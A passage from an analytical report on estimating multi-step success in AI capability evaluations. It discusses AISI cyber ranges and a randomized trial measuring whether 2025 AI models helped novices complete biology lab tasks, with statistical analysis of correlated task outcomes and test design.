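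Zero Energy also lacks a ready-made list of steps, because AISI did not plan a route through it as it had for The Last Ones. The models found their own routes. Evaluators could still record what each run did, but two successful runs might share few steps. A single chain of probabilities would then not describe the network or the model's options, and evaluators would need something closer to an attack tree.

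### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

The trial in biology has more participants and clearer results for separate tasks. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Seventy-seven could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

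Three of the trial's five tasks formed the core workflow: cell culture, molecular cloning and the production of a harmless virus. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did, so the trial found no significant effect of AI on completing the core workflow.

The rates for cloning and virus production below follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

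| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| Independent product | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Product allowing for the prerequisite | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Measured completion of all three | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Weakest-link estimate | 15.6% | 11.8% |

Multiplying the success rates for the three tasks underestimated the share of people who completed all three, by a factor of 2.7 in the AI group and 5.5 in the internet group. If success at each task had been independent, two or three people in the whole trial would have completed all three. Nine did, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 1,000. The weakest-link rule overestimated completion by a factor of three in the AI group and nearly two in the internet group.

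Part of the dependence came from the rules. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so multiplying by the cell culture rate counts the same obstacle twice. Leaving that rate out gives the "prerequisite" row, which predicts about four completions instead of nine.

The remaining gap arises because success at cloning and success at virus production were correlated. Of the 23 people who produced the virus, nine (39%) also succeeded at cloning, compared with 17% of all participants. Attendance explains some of this, because 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failing whatever they had not finished. Among the 128 who attended regularly, the product of the step success rates, which assumes the steps are independent, rises to 3.0% in the AI group and 1.9% in the internet group. Measured completion was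 6.3% and 7.8% respectively, so attendance does not explain the whole difference.

Differences in ability probably explain some of the rest. Hong and colleagues fitted several Bayesian models to the results of all five tasks. Models that gave each participant an individual skill level predicted left-out results much better than models that used only the task and the group (predictive accuracy scores of −309 and −363, where higher is better). The advantage was smaller among regular attenders, which suggests that "skill" in the full analysis partly reflects attendance. Participants with higher scores on a nonverbal reasoning test were also more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task for which the researchers analysed such characteristics.

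The pooled model estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Its estimate for the core workflow was 1.32, but the measured ratio was 0.79, because one fewer person finished with AI than without it. Multiplying the ratios for the three separate tasks gives 1.6. The trial had only nine completions in total, so the interval around the measured ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is too wide to distinguish between these estimates.

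AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked within tasks. The exception was the final stage of cloning, which had to succeed for anyone to complete the core workflow. Averaging across the stages would have made AI look more useful for the whole workflow than the completion counts do.

### Wrong inputs in the trial's own forecast

Before the trial, the researchers made their own forecast to decide how many people to recruit. They assumed a success rate for each task and a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and success at virus production. These assumptions gave completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Treating the tasks as independent would have given 13% and 31%.

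Both methods gave forecasts that were far too high because two of the assumed task rates were too high. The researchers expected 58.5% of the internet group to succeed at cloning and 42% to produce the virus, but the measured rates were 18.4% and 11.8%. Their assumption for cell culture, 53%, was nearly right. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, also overestimated whole-pathway success, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it. Here, treating the steps as independent or correlated changed the forecast by less than half, while the errors in the task rates made it several times too high.

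The assumed correlation of 0.40 was also too high for the measured rates. In the AI group, the success rates on the two tasks were 69% and 18%, so their correlation could not exceed about 0.32. A correlation of 0.40 would imply that more people succeeded at both tasks than succeeded at virus production. An analyst who applies a fixed correlation to new step scores should first check the result against the Fréchet bounds.

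The trial also differed from a single attempt at a pathway because participants could try each task as often as time allowed, work on several at once and keep what they had already achieved. They did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project or obtain their own materials and equipment. The result is good evidence that people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at others, but it is not an estimate of how often a novice could carry out a real project. The estimated benefit of AI is for models from the summer of 2025.

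### What a proper test would need

To test the methods, evaluators would need the outcomes of every step and of the whole pathway from the same attempts, repeated on many targets. They would record whether each step succeeded, failed or never began, and whether each run ended because it got stuck or because its budget ran out. AISI's posts on The Last Ones show average progress and the best and worst runs, but not how often each step succeeded among the runs that reached it.

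Applying the chain rule to those records would only reproduce the measured completion rate. Evaluators would also have to test the steps separately on the same kinds of target and record each method's estimate before running the whole pathway. The experiment by Wan and colleagues on chains of web-service jobs comes closest to this design. The risk models that rely on expert judgement have had no comparable test.

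The running example shows roughly how many attempts such a test requires. The independent product is 0.194, and the pathway probability with easy and hard targets is 0.373. After ten attempts, the standard error would be about 0.15, almost as large as the difference. Evaluators would need about 45 attempts, each on a fresh target, for an 80% chance of detecting that the product was wrong. Rejecting the weakest-link estimate of 0.5 would take about 120 attempts.

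Those numbers apply to one AI system and one pathway. Building 120 networks would be impractical if each took months, but evaluators could vary the defences on a smaller set and run each version several times. They would then have to treat the runs on one network as related, since ten runs on each of 12 networks give less information about target difficulty than one run on each of 120.

Restarting runs from the middle would help explain any error. If a model stalls at step 11, evaluators can start a fresh run at step 12 with everything that success at step 11 would have provided. They can also test step 11 alone. A model that fails the isolated step lacks the skill for it. If it passes the isolated step but keeps stalling there in full runs, the more likely cause is the length of the task or the state left by earlier steps.

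Researchers in the biology trial recorded each participant's result on every task, so much of the necessary information already exists. A table showing how many people in each group succeeded at each combination of tasks would let other analysts compare all the methods on the same data. It would also show how often people who failed at one task succeeded at the others, which the published totals only partly show.
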